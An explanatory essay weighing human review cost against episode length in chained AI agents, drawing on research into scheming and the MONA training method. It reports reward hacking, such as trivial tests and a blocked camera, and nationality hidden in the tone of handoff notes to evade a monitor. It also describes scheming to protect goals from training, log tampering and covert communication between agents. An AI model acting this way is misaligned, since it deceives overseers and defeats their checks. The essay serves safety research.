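# Episode length and human review load in chained AI agent systems

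## Why long jobs are cut into short agent episodes, and what that costs

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that works through a task over many steps without a person directing each one. People can give a long job to one agent, or divide it among a series of agents that each work for a short stretch and pass on the result, with a person checking the work in between. With shorter stretches, each agent does less before someone checks its work, but someone has to check more often.

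Suppose a software migration, in which a company moves an application from one programming language to another, will take an agent 160 hours. The company could let one agent run for all 160 hours and review the result at the end, or it could split the job into 20 episodes of eight hours or 160 episodes of one hour and review each. The table shows the number of reviews, including the last one, at which someone accepts the finished application. For illustration, it assumes that in each review the reviewer spends 15 minutes opening the work and recalling what it was for, then three minutes reading each hour of agent work.

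| How the job runs | Reviews | Fixed time | Reading time | Total reviewer time | Most work an unseen error can spoil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 160 hours | 1 | 15 minutes | 8 hours | 8.25 hours | 160 hours |
| 20 stretches of 8 hours | 20 | 5 hours | 8 hours | 13 hours | 8 hours |
| 160 stretches of 1 hour | 160 | 40 hours | 8 hours | 48 hours | 1 hour |

Reading takes eight hours however the company divides the job, but the reviewer spends the 15 minutes once, 20 times or 160 times. With one-hour stretches, the reviewer needs more than a working week to check four working weeks of agent work. The main benefit of shorter stretches is that the company finds mistakes earlier. Suppose the agent misreads the layout of the database ten hours in. In the single run, it builds another 150 hours of work on the misreading. If the reviewer spots the problem at the next review, the company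 loses six hours of work with eight-hour stretches and at most one hour with one-hour stretches.

The single run is no longer a fanciful option. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by their 50% time horizon: the length of task, in the time a person would need for it, at which an agent succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's evidence in November 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the update found that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At a person's pace the 160-hour migration is four working weeks, which is two doublings away. (Succeeding half the time is, of course, a poor standard for an application that a company depends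 on.)

Some real migrations are already much bigger. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Anthropic's model Claude to move Bun, a widely used set of JavaScript tools, from the language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, and Sumner, who works at Anthropic, estimates that a small team would have needed a full year. The agents took 11 days, at one point with 64 working at once. Sumner read outputs to look for problems, then corrected the instructions that had produced them. He could not have reviewed everything, because the agents saved their changes 6,502 times. At five minutes for each set of changes, a full review would have taken about 540 hours, roughly twice the number of hours in 11 days. When moving a website, the developer behind Code with Andrea instead usually ran no more than two agents at a time, so as to review the output of every session closely.

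### Episodes, handoffs and checkpoints

An episode is the stretch over which one agent runs. Episodes that together carry out one long job form a chain, and a handoff is the point where one episode ends and its work passes to the next. A checkpoint is a handoff, or a pause within an episode, at which a person reviews the work before it continues. The checkpoint interval is the amount of agent work between two checkpoints, and it is eight hours in the middle row of the table.

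Engineers first cut long jobs into episodes because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that long-running agents "must work in discrete sessions", each of which begins with no memory of the one before. According to an engineer at Anthropic, software handles each handoff by clearing the context window, starting a fresh agent, and giving it a structured record of the previous agent's state and the next steps. The drawback is that the record has to contain enough for the new agent to pick up the work cleanly. Clearing the window this way fixed a problem with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work too early as the window filled.

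Memory is becoming a weaker reason to cut jobs into short episodes, though. The same engineer dropped the fresh starts when Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped showing the behavior. The engineer still divided the work into rounds (ten for one application) and had a second AI agent grade each one, but with Opus 4.6 dropped the rounds and had the work graded once, at the end. None of these gradings was a checkpoint in the sense used here, because no person took part.

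If agents can remember enough to keep going, the reason for stopping them has to be oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls it impossible for people to approve every action once agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions, and recommends human decisions at defined points instead. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, observes that an agent cannot run unattended if a person must review each action before it happens. Someone therefore has to choose the points for review. In *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), the software pauses the action at such a point, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (2026) describes a working system for experiments on ad-ranking models, with a checkpoint at the end of every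 stage. There an engineer can approve the next stage, ask for changes or end the session. This lets the engineer catch a code change based on something a model made up before anyone launches a training run with it.

### What training rewards, and for how long

Another reason to keep episodes short concerns the goals an agent pursues. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report written at the funder Open Philanthropy, examines whether advanced AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later, which Carlsmith calls scheming. He puts the chance at about 25% for goal-directed systems that are capable enough to scheme and are trained with standard methods, but stresses that this is a rough personal judgement. Training on tasks with a shorter horizon is among the fairly simple measures he thinks may reduce the risk.

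According to Carlsmith, scheming has three preconditions. The model must understand that it is a model in training and know what the training rewards. It must have a beyond-episode goal, meaning that it cares about what happens after the episode ends. And it must expect that earning reward now will bring power, to itself or to other AI systems, that serves this goal. The horizon matters because a model that cares about nothing after the episode has no reason to seek power for later use.

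A model that cares only about its reward on the episode could still be dangerous before the episode ends. Carlsmith notes that such a model may deceive people to get that reward, and that if the episode lasts a month, it has an incentive to support any attempt to seize control of the reward process that would bring it reward within the month. Episode length therefore also matters for models that are not schemers.

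But "episode" here doesn't mean the eight-hour stretch in the migration. Carlsmith defines the *incentivized episode* as the span of time over which training actively punishes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode cannot be longer than six months, because nothing after July 1 can affect any update to the model. It may well be much shorter. He distinguishes this from the *intuitive episode*, which is whatever natural-looking unit the developers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user.

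The period developers call an episode often matches the incentivized episode, which is the period over which training pushes the agent to maximize reward, but the two can differ. In Carlsmith's example, an agent can each day either take one unit of reward for itself or give ten units to the next day's agent, and the developers call each day an episode. If training pushes the agent to give, the incentivized episode is longer than a day. Whether it does depends on details of the training algorithm, so Carlsmith warns against inferring the agent's horizon from the developers' label.

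Training directly pushes a model to look only as far ahead as the end of the incentivized episode, but the model can end up with goals that extend further. Carlsmith imagines a model rewarded for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. The model might learn to want coins within ten minutes, or to want as many coins as possible over all time, since the second goal could earn about as much reward in training.

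The model's developer set the length of the training episode before the company with the migration used the model. The company chooses the length of the working episode, eight hours or one hour, and this choice does not change the training. A model that learned to plan a month ahead can still do so when the company stops it after an hour. Whether short episodes of either kind keep an agent from having long-term goals depends on what happens at the boundary between episodes.

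### How short-horizon agents could do long-horizon work

Suppose the boundaries work and no agent in the chain cares about anything beyond its own episode. An obvious objection is that the migration is still a 160-hour job, and someone has to aim at completing it. If none of the agents does, it is hard to see how they will complete it.

Carlsmith answers with an example in which you want to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but have no idea how. You have an AI that can work out a plan, and good next steps as circumstances change. It cares only about whether you reward the step it has just proposed, and it is not powerful enough to take over the reward process. If you can recognise a good next step when you see one, even though you could not have thought of it, the AI's best way to get its reward is to propose steps that lead towards the billion dollars.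 An AI that cares only about its next reward can therefore help you reach a long-term goal that you could not have reached alone.

People fear superhuman planning towards a distant goal, and Carlsmith grants that it still happens here. But he argues that the AI plans ahead only in the ways that your short-term judgements reward. If you can tell ethical steps from unethical ones, it has no reason to slip in steps that gather power for itself. If it fools you, the most likely result is a plan that looks good but doesn't work, which is bad but much better than a plan for a takeover. He adds in a footnote that such an AI may be best thought of as a succession of distinct agents, each looking a very short way ahead, which is close to a description of a chain.

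The argument depends heavily on the person's ability to recognise good steps. This looks reasonable in a migration, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Anthropic (2026) also points out in its guide to large code migrations that many codebases come with tests that agents can use to check their work. Other long jobs have no such tests. According to Faisal's account of the METR update, models still fall short of people on open-ended work that calls for judgement. Reviewers of such work have little to rely on except their own judgement.

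Carlsmith lists four reasons to remain pessimistic and calls them all fair. Some tasks may be too hard for people to supervise. His example, which he credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is building steerable nanotechnology. Developers may not control their systems' goals well enough to build one with only short-term goals. A powerful system with short-term goals may be fairly easy to turn into a dangerous one with long-term goals, a worry Carlsmith says he shares. And the method may not be competitive with training an AI to pursue long-term goals directly.

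The doubt about control is a bigger problem for the billion-dollar example than the short list suggests. Elsewhere in the report, Carlsmith treats rewarding a model's short-term behaviour according to how well it seems to serve a long-term result as a way of producing beyond-episode goals. The person in the example does more or less this. The problem doesn't arise there only because the AI is assumed to care about nothing but its immediate reward, which a developer would have to find a way to bring about.

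The doubt about competitiveness is the one that an estimate of review time can help settle. Carlsmith describes a person judging next steps but doesn't appear to count that person's time. In the migration, judging a step every hour takes 48 hours of a reviewer's time, while a rival who reviews once at the end spends a little over eight. Carlsmith thinks people might well train systems with long-term goals even where short-horizon ones would do, and there are commercial reasons to think he is right.

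### What decides the interval

Shorter episodes can limit how far ahead an agent has reason to plan and how much work an error can spoil. But they require more reviews, and each review adds a fixed overhead, however little there is to read. The balance between these effects depends on five quantities.

The most obvious factor is the hazard rate, *h*, which is the chance per hour of work that the agent makes an error that spoils what follows. *Cadence* (2026) reports an experiment in which an automated monitor inspected coding agents every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps. Among runs in poor health, the share of tasks solved fell from 23.87% with checks every 3 steps to 14.19% with checks every 15. Among healthy runs, it was at least 88.28% at every interval. The monitor was software and the intervals were measured in steps, so we can infer little from the percentages about human reviewers. But one would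 expect the same pattern with them, with frequent checks helping far more when work is going wrong.

Undetected errors also cause rework, because an agent has to redo whatever it built on them. Rework may hardly matter where agent time is cheap. Anthropic's guide describes how Mike Krieger, who co-leads one of its teams, moved a Python program to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. He ran the entire migration, revised the rules based on the result, and discarded the output each time until the third run. Someone who can rerun a whole job like this has less need to catch errors halfway. The approach would be unsuitable for payments to suppliers, because a second run cannot reverse them.

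Review time has a fixed part, *a*, which a reviewer spends at every checkpoint however little there is to read, and a per-item part, *b*, which grows with the amount of work under review. In the table, *a* is 15 minutes and *b* is three minutes per hour of agent work, so shorter intervals increase total review time only through *a*. The table also assumes that the hundredth review is as careful as the first, which favors short intervals. *Agent-Native Applications* warns that review quality can decline when requests for approval come too often or under time pressure.

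The remaining quantity is the value the company places on a short horizon for its own sake. No timesheet records it, but the table shows how large it would have to be to justify shorter episodes. Moving from eight-hour to one-hour episodes adds 35 hours of reviewer time. If errors are equally likely at any moment and every review catches them, the move saves an average of three and a half hours of rework per error. Even if an hour of agent time cost as much as an hour of reviewer time, the agent would have to make ten errors during the migration for the savings to match the added review. With two errors, the move would save seven hours, and the company would be spending the other 28 for the short horizon alone.

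## What a boundary between episodes must do to limit an agent's horizon

Those 28 hours of review buy shorter working episodes, but it was in training that the model learned how far ahead to plan.

### Pausing an agent does not retrain it

Suppose a developer trains a model on software tasks that last a week, and scores each attempt on Friday. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make whatever the model did in high-scoring weeks more likely. This includes actions on Monday that had no benefit until Friday. Over thousands of attempts, this favors a model that chooses its actions on Monday for their effects on Friday.

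A company that deploys a trained model normally doesn't change its weights. If it stops the agent after an hour and starts a new one, the new agent has the same weights, its predecessor's notes and a barely started application. It can easily work out that 159 hours of work remain. It can also plan beyond its own hour, just as a chess player who has to leave the board after every move can still plan ten moves ahead.

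The pause between episodes gives a person a chance to interrupt a long plan. For example, an agent might write a test in hour 2 that almost any code would pass, so that the code it writes in hour 30 looks correct. A careful reviewer may reject the test, but if a hurried one approves it because it looks valid, the agent can continue the plan in the next episode.

Short training episodes don't guarantee short-sighted behavior. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) notes that language models write coherent paragraphs even though they learn by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model trained on one-hour episodes may likewise follow a week-long plan, although its training never rewarded it for what happened after the first hour.

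The two kinds of episode merge when a developer trains its next model on records of deployed work, because the reviewer's approvals and rejections may then become rewards. For a boundary to limit an agent's horizon in training, rewards from later episodes must not count towards earlier ones, agents must not pass each other anything that nobody has reviewed, and the reviewer must judge each step without waiting to see how it turns out.

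### Keeping later rewards out

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed a training method along these lines called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking. In reward hacking, an agent earns a high reward in a way its developers would reject if they understood it. The multi-step kind takes at least two steps, none of which is enough alone, such as the weak test in hour 2 and the bad code in hour 30.

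In ordinary reinforcement learning, training pushes the agent to choose the action at step *t* that maximizes the expected value of

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿrₜ₊ₙ

Here rₜ is the reward for step *t*, the episode ends *n* steps later, and γ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. Under MONA, the agent maximizes only

rₜ + Aₜ

where Aₜ is the approval: an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the job. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens next. If the agent writes a thorough test in hour 2, an overseer who expects it to help later can approve it, and the agent gets its reward immediately. If the agent writes a weak one, the benefit comes in hour 30, and hour 30 is not in the sum.

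Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence every later state and reward in the episode, while a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the current state and reward. The current reward includes the overseer's approval, so the agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step. MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacks that take a single step.

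Developers can also choose a middle option that counts the real rewards of the next *M* steps and uses an approval in place of all later rewards. This cuts off distant rewards completely, rather than shrinking them gradually as discounting with γ does. *M* is the closest thing the method has to a setting for episode length.

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained in the ordinary way was cheating heavily. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. It earned less reward in training than the ordinary agent but did better on a separate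 set of good tests.

Both agents received the same grades for the same steps. The only difference was whether the reward for the code also counted towards writing the tests. A developer who grades every checkpoint but still adds the grades up over the whole job has therefore not created a boundary. Splitting up the record of a job is not enough either. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how the Chinese company Z.ai, in training its model GLM-5.3, splits long records of an agent's attempts into compacted segments. Such segments shorten the incentivized episode only if rewards earned after a segment ends do not count towards the actions in it.

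The researchers studied longer sequences, of up to 50 steps, in a toy problem called Camera Dropbox. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid and earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees one go in. But an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both boxes in and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent cheated 0% of the time and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

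When the researchers started with an agent that always cheated, training with MONA stopped the cheating. This suggests that the MONA agent's good behavior was not merely a failure to discover the trick. The researchers also varied the horizon and found that agents cheated more often as it grew.

### What one agent passes to the next

Agents in a chain have to share something, at least the code and a note on what to do next. Another *MONA* experiment shows how much information such a note can carry. An agent read a loan application, rewrote it without the applicant's nationality, and then decided whether to grant the loan from the rewritten version alone. A second model read each rewritten version and penalized any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that the right answer always matched the applicant's nationality (yes for the Welsh, no for the English) but matched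 their finances only 70% of the time. An agent that didn't know the nationality could therefore average at most 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The ordinary agent scored above 0.4, while the penalties stayed below 0.002 out of a possible 1. The agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. Given identical finances, it described a Welsh applicant's debts as low and an English applicant's as a cause for concern. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the swap did not change its score.

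The penalty may not have been what drove the agent to hide what it was doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone instead. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

A person reading a handoff note faces much the same problem as the monitoring model. Every sentence may be true and relevant, and the note may still contain a message to the next agent that the reviewer can't see. Reading more carefully would help a little, but ending the first agent's reward at the boundary helps more, because training then gives that agent no reason to send such a message.

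An agent with goals of its own might send a message to a later agent anyway, so the boundary must also restrict the channels between them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated. In the migration, a company that wanted each hour to be a separate episode would have to start every agent on a clean machine, with no leftover logins, scheduled jobs or temporary files, and with only the files and notes that someone had reviewed. Even then, the application itself passes from agent to agent, and a reviewer who spends three minutes on an hour's work will not see everything in it.

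### Judging a step without its results

The hardest condition for a developer to accept is that reviewers must grade a step before they know whether it worked. Farquhar and colleagues found that reward hacking came back when approval depended on a seemingly safe test of the outcome, even though each step was still trained separately. In their loan task, they replaced the overseer's opinion of each rewritten application with the loan decision made by a frozen copy of the model. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later self, but it learned to coordinate with the frozen copy, using tone to push it towards the answer that matched the applicant's nationality.

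The paper ranks ways of producing the approval by how much they depend on results. In the strictest, the overseers ask whether the step would help if they had to finish the job themselves. This is safe but wasteful, since it rules out any plan the overseers couldn't carry out. The researchers expect that a looser version will often be right, in which the overseers predict how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next. In the loosest, the overseers wait for the real outcome and score the step by that, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

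Outside help can also let results influence the overseers' approval again. If the overseers consult a prediction market on the loans, traders may spot the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score. The overseers then approve the step without knowing why it works.

The company with the migration can still use later results to repair its application. If a bug from hour 3 turns up in hour 90, someone should fix it. The agent's horizon grows when a developer uses that discovery in training to penalize the work done in hour 3. The incentivized episode is then at least 87 hours long, however many times the agent stopped in between.

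Discarding such information has a drawback, and some researchers want agents to take more account of consequences. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* treats recent incidents as some evidence that agents can know what an action will lead to without giving that knowledge weight when they act. It proposes training agents on what happens after they act. That may well make an agent less careless, but it extends the period over which training rewards it, which MONA is meant to prevent. A developer could try to get the same care by having the overseer withhold approval from steps that look reckless, but this works only for recklessness that the overseer can recognise in advance.

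### What a binding boundary costs in performance

What MONA gives up is named after "Move 37", which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts took the move for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues think that an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, and that it will almost by definition earn less measured reward than an ordinary agent.

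The loss in performance need not be large. A proof shows that if the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do from each point onwards, the agent will do at least as well as the expert, and that if it reflects the best possible play, the agent will play optimally. In the programming task, where the measured reward was a poor guide, giving up some of it produced better work.

Real overseers are less accurate than these proofs assume. The 99.9% in Camera Dropbox came from approval that the researchers calculated from a perfect solution. When they added noise to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to perform well. So when reviewers have worse foresight, episodes must be longer to get the work done, which leaves more room for hacks.

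Heath replaced the perfect overseer with simple statistical models trained on examples to predict which actions tend to lead to cheating. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Imperfect approval may be safe but nearly useless, or the agent may just as easily not have learned much yet, since this run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath tried most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The result is a warning about how much MONA depends on good approval, but it is little evidence of how well human reviewers would do.

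Farquhar and colleagues offer two rules for choosing the size of a step. It should be the largest unit the overseers can evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than anything in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. When they changed Camera Dropbox so that blocking the camera took two or three boxes, agents could have a longer horizon without cheating. Outside a toy problem, nobody knows in advance how many steps the easiest hack will take, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative guess.

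In January 2025, MONA's designers advised against using it on the systems of the day, which they thought were too weak and too easy to monitor to justify its drawbacks. They made an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures and do not trust the monitor to catch them.

### Whether short episodes keep goals short

The experiments measured cheating, but an agent that doesn't cheat can still have goals that extend beyond the episode. People who have thought hard about the issue disagree about whether shorter training episodes make such goals less likely.

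Carlsmith's point that training gives no direct pressure to look beyond the incentivized episode applies equally to five-minute and month-long episodes. He still thinks long episodes raise the risk somewhat, because a model trained on them gets more practice reasoning about distant consequences and understands them better, which is part of what a schemer would need. He also has an intuition, which he calls very hazy and cannot justify, that a model used to caring about the next month is more likely to end up caring about the indefinite future.

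Short episodes can also raise the risk if people reward each step for how well it seems to serve a distant aim, as in the billion-dollar example. A developer who wants an AI to maximize next year's profit will be tempted to do this, because waiting a year for each result takes too long. If the model comes to care about the profit itself, how far ahead it looks depends on what the evaluators have in mind, not on the length of the episode. Carlsmith adds that such evaluations are imprecise. Evaluators may think a model's behavior will make the company successful in three years but be unable to tell whether it will also do great harm, so they could instill the wrong long-term goal without noticing.

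MONA's approval looks a lot like this. The overseer rewards a short step for its long-term promise, which is how a developer would produce the kind of goal Carlsmith worries about. Farquhar and colleagues write that MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning gives for multi-step hacks, but that a model whose developers have given it a "character" may pursue such hacks anyway. A developer could therefore satisfy every condition for a binding boundary and still produce a model with long-term goals.

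The computer scientists Barak and Edelman are more optimistic. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, they expect the great majority of AI's power to come from systems with short-term goals, such as writing a piece of software or designing a bridge, where someone can evaluate the work on its own merits. Nobody can assess a company's strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out, and Barak and Edelman think the world is too chaotic for superhuman planning to be of much use over years. They expect a human chief executive with AI engineers to be able to compete with a firm run entirely by AI.

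Part of their evidence comes from Swedish army entrance tests, on which the heads of large companies scored lower than doctors (6.7 against 7.4) despite earning three times as much. This is weak support, since the result may show that test scores matter less for running a company than for practising medicine, but not what a system that planned better than any person could achieve.

Barak and Edelman's definition of "short-term" also has little to do with hours. The 160-hour migration counts as short-term work because someone can test the finished application. If they are right, developers have less need to train AI systems to run companies for years, but that is no reason to prefer 160 one-hour episodes to a single long one.

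They also claim that short-term systems "cannot by design have any long-term goals". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed with this claim, and in his reply he described two ways a model trained only on short tasks could acquire long-term goals.

In one scenario, a model that writes code learns to cover up problems, for example by tampering with logs. Its developers find out weeks later from users, label the incidents as bad behavior and train on them. This selects against tampering that comes to light, but a model can also satisfy the new training by caring about whether anyone will ever find out, which is a long-term goal. Each late discovery that developers train on lengthens the model's horizon a little more, as the bug from hour 3 did. Christiano guessed that there was a 40% chance of tampering becoming a significant problem if developers kept to roughly the methods of the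 time. Edelman objected that companies would have to ignore the danger Christiano was describing. They might do so, because retraining on known failures is the obvious way to fix them.

The other way doesn't require any mistake by the developers. If a model acquires some long-term goal during training, it has a reason to score well so that training doesn't change the goal. Many long-term goals would lead to high scores for this reason, but very few short-term goals would. Christiano thought there was about a 25% chance that this would become a serious problem, soon enough to matter and resistant to simple fixes. Edelman replied that it would have to happen extremely consistently to undermine their position. Christiano agreed that an inconsistent problem would be much better, but thought developers might still select for long-term goals. If 95% of systems have short-term goals and keep getting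 caught tampering, developers will choose the 5% with long-term goals, which behave well.

At the time, this was speculation about models that did not exist. Højmark and Newman (2026) have since observed one part of it, which they describe in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. In transcripts of routine tests at Apollo Research, which studies scheming in AI models, they noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions might change later models through training. For instance, it considered that a misaligned action now could make similar actions more likely in future. It did this unprompted, in tests that did not mention training. OpenAI reports similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning, including requests to leave some of its outputs out of training.

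A model that wanted to protect its goals from training would have to reason in this way. The goals GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting were ones it believed its developers wanted, so the transcripts are not evidence of scheming. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of elaborate reasoning about how to earn reward. They did not compare models trained on episodes of different lengths, so we cannot tell whether shorter episodes would have prevented the habit. But the finding reveals a gap in any boundary between episodes. While training continues, what a model does in one episode changes the weights of the models that run in later ones, and clean machines and careful reviewers cannot prevent this.

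### How much safety each kind of shortening buys

When a company uses a model that someone else trained, shortening runs from eight hours to one gives reviewers more chances to interrupt a plan, but it probably changes the model's horizon very little.

Developers can expect more from shortening the training episode, provided they also stop later results from affecting the reward. Training then no longer rewards most hacks that need more steps than the horizon covers. An agent may still learn some of these hacks, because it can stumble on the first half of one for other reasons and then exploit it. The effect on goals that extend beyond the episode is much less certain. Carlsmith gives only modest reasons to expect shorter episodes to help, and those reasons are much weaker if the reward depends on how well each step seems to serve a distant aim.

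Nobody has measured how episode length affects a model's horizon in a way that could be compared with reviewer time. That would require training otherwise identical models on episodes of an hour, a day and a week, then testing how often each one acts on goals that extend beyond its episode. The closest anyone has come is varying the horizon in Camera Dropbox, which uses a grid of sixteen squares. For now, a company can ask its supplier how long the training episodes were and whether later results counted towards earlier steps. The answers would help it estimate the model's horizon, which adding pauses would do little to change.

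## Measuring what a review costs: the fixed part and the part that grows with the work

Extra pauses may do little to change a model's horizon, but they certainly take up a reviewer's time, and a company can measure that time for itself. One review takes roughly

a + bL

where *a* is the fixed cost, *b* the cost per hour of agent work and *L* the checkpoint interval. A job of *T* hours needs *T*/*L* reviews, so the whole job takes

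(T/L)(a + bL) = aT/L + bT

of reviewer time.

Most of the fixed part of a review comes before the reviewer reads anything. Reviewers have to stop what they were doing, remember what the job is for and what they approved last time, and open the code and the agent's notes. After reading, they have to record a decision.

The per-item part consists of reading the work, running it, and tracing any errors to their source. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) observed in *When Should Users Check?* that users trace errors by reading through the agent's history from the start. For AI-written code, reading may be the smaller share of the work. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 software practitioners how they review pull requests (code changes submitted for review) written by people and by AI. For the AI-written ones, respondents put more priority on running the code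 and inspecting the tests, and more often rewrote part of the logic themselves as a check. About 55% considered their own reasoning through the critical cases enough evidence to approve an AI's change, compared with 29% for a person's. Respondents reported habits, not timings, but their answers suggest that the three minutes per hour of work assumed earlier for the 160-hour migration was low. The next table allows six minutes per hour and keeps the fixed part at 15 minutes.

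| Interval | Reviews | Time for one full review | Fixed time | Reading and testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 160 | 21 minutes | 40 hours | 16 hours | 56 hours |
| 3 hours | 54 | 33 minutes | 13.5 hours | 16 hours | 29.5 hours |
| 6 hours | 27 | 51 minutes | 6.75 hours | 16 hours | 22.75 hours |
| 24 hours | 7 | 2 hours 39 minutes | 1.75 hours | 16 hours | 17.75 hours |

(Where the interval does not divide evenly into 160, the last review covers whatever is left.)

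Doubling *b* adds eight hours to the job at every interval, so it doesn't affect which interval to choose. The savings shrink quickly as intervals get longer. Moving from one hour to three saves 26.5 hours of reviewer time, while moving from six hours to 24 saves only five. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company and found that the median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on reviews. At that rate, one person would need between six and nine weeks to complete the 56 hours of review in the top row.

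### Two other ways the cost can grow

The formula adds the same review time for the 24th hour of work in a batch as for the first. The 24th hour may take longer, because the reviewer has to check that it fits with the other 23. Suppose the reviewer spends an extra minute on every pair of hours in a batch. A one-hour batch has no pairs, a three-hour batch has three, a six-hour batch has 15, and a 24-hour batch has 276. The 24-hour review then takes seven and a quarter hours instead of two hours 39 minutes. Over the whole job, the pairs add 6.6 hours of reviewing if reviews happen every six hours, and 29.6 hours if they happen every 24.

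The formula also holds only if reviewers never reread work they have approved. If they reread everything from the beginning at each review, then with one-hour intervals they read one hour of work, then two, and so on up to 160. That adds up to 160 × 161 / 2 = 12,880 hours of work, which takes 1,288 hours to read at six minutes per hour of work. With 24-hour intervals, they read 24, 48, 72, 96, 120, 144 and finally 160 hours of work, a total of 664 hours, which takes 66.4 hours to read.

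| Interval | Only new work, constant difficulty | Only new work, harder in large batches | Everything reread each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 56 hours | 56 hours | 1,328 hours |
| 3 hours | 30 hours | 32 hours | 459 hours |
| 6 hours | 23 hours | 29 hours | 233 hours |
| 24 hours | 18 hours | 47 hours | 68 hours |

The totals, rounded to the nearest hour, include the fixed time for each review. If large batches are harder to review, longer intervals eventually stop saving time, and reviewing every 24 hours takes more total time than reviewing every six. If reviewers reread everything, short intervals can take 33 working weeks of review for four weeks of work. The best interval therefore depends on which column describes the team.

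Rereading is a reasonable assumption for some kinds of work. In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, Luo and Ding (2026) model a person who inspects the whole partial draft at each review, so each review costs more than the one before. They tested their theory on literature reviews and web pages. These are short enough to reread, and a late paragraph can easily contradict an early one.

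Software reviewers normally see only what has changed, but they sometimes look beyond it. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, examined 92,042 review comments on code changes that agents had submitted to 2,034 projects. In 6.5% of the comments, the reviewer named existing code outside the change, and the odds of this rose by 35% for each tenfold increase in the number of code files. Farrag's method misses many such references, and reviewers presumably look at much existing code without commenting on it. Even so, 6.5% is far from rereading everything. In a migration that starts with an empty project, one might expect *b* to rise slowly as the application grows, but not to become several times larger.

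### What happens to review time and accuracy as the work gets bigger

Many studies of how long code reviews take measure the wrong thing. *DeputyDev* (2025), a paper about an AI reviewing tool tested at the company Tata 1mg, reports almost no correlation between the number of lines changed and review time (0.095, 0.004 and 0.052 in three groups of changes). Taken at face value, this would mean *b* is close to zero.

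But in one of those groups the average review took 240 hours, for changes that averaged 69 lines. That is far longer than anyone needs to read 69 lines, so the measured time evidently included time spent waiting for a reviewer. A few very long waits pulled up the average (the median was about 46 minutes). The analysis also left out the largest quarter of changes and the smallest tenth, which tends to weaken any correlation with size.

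Elapsed time is also a poor measure of review effort in *An Empirical Study on the Amount of Changes Required for Merge Request* (2025). In the projects it covers, the time taken to complete a review was not strongly related to the amount of code changed during it. The number of comments was, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.71 in four projects. Comments are a better sign of effort than elapsed time, although some of the correlation exists because comments cause changes.

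*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites data that the analytics vendor Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Between each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use, the median time in review rose by 441.5%. Developers also merged 31.3% more changes with no review at all, which suggests that the delay came from overloaded reviewers and long queues rather than more careful reading. Treating time in review as reviewer time would therefore probably overstate the work, because it would imply that each review now needs more than five times as much.

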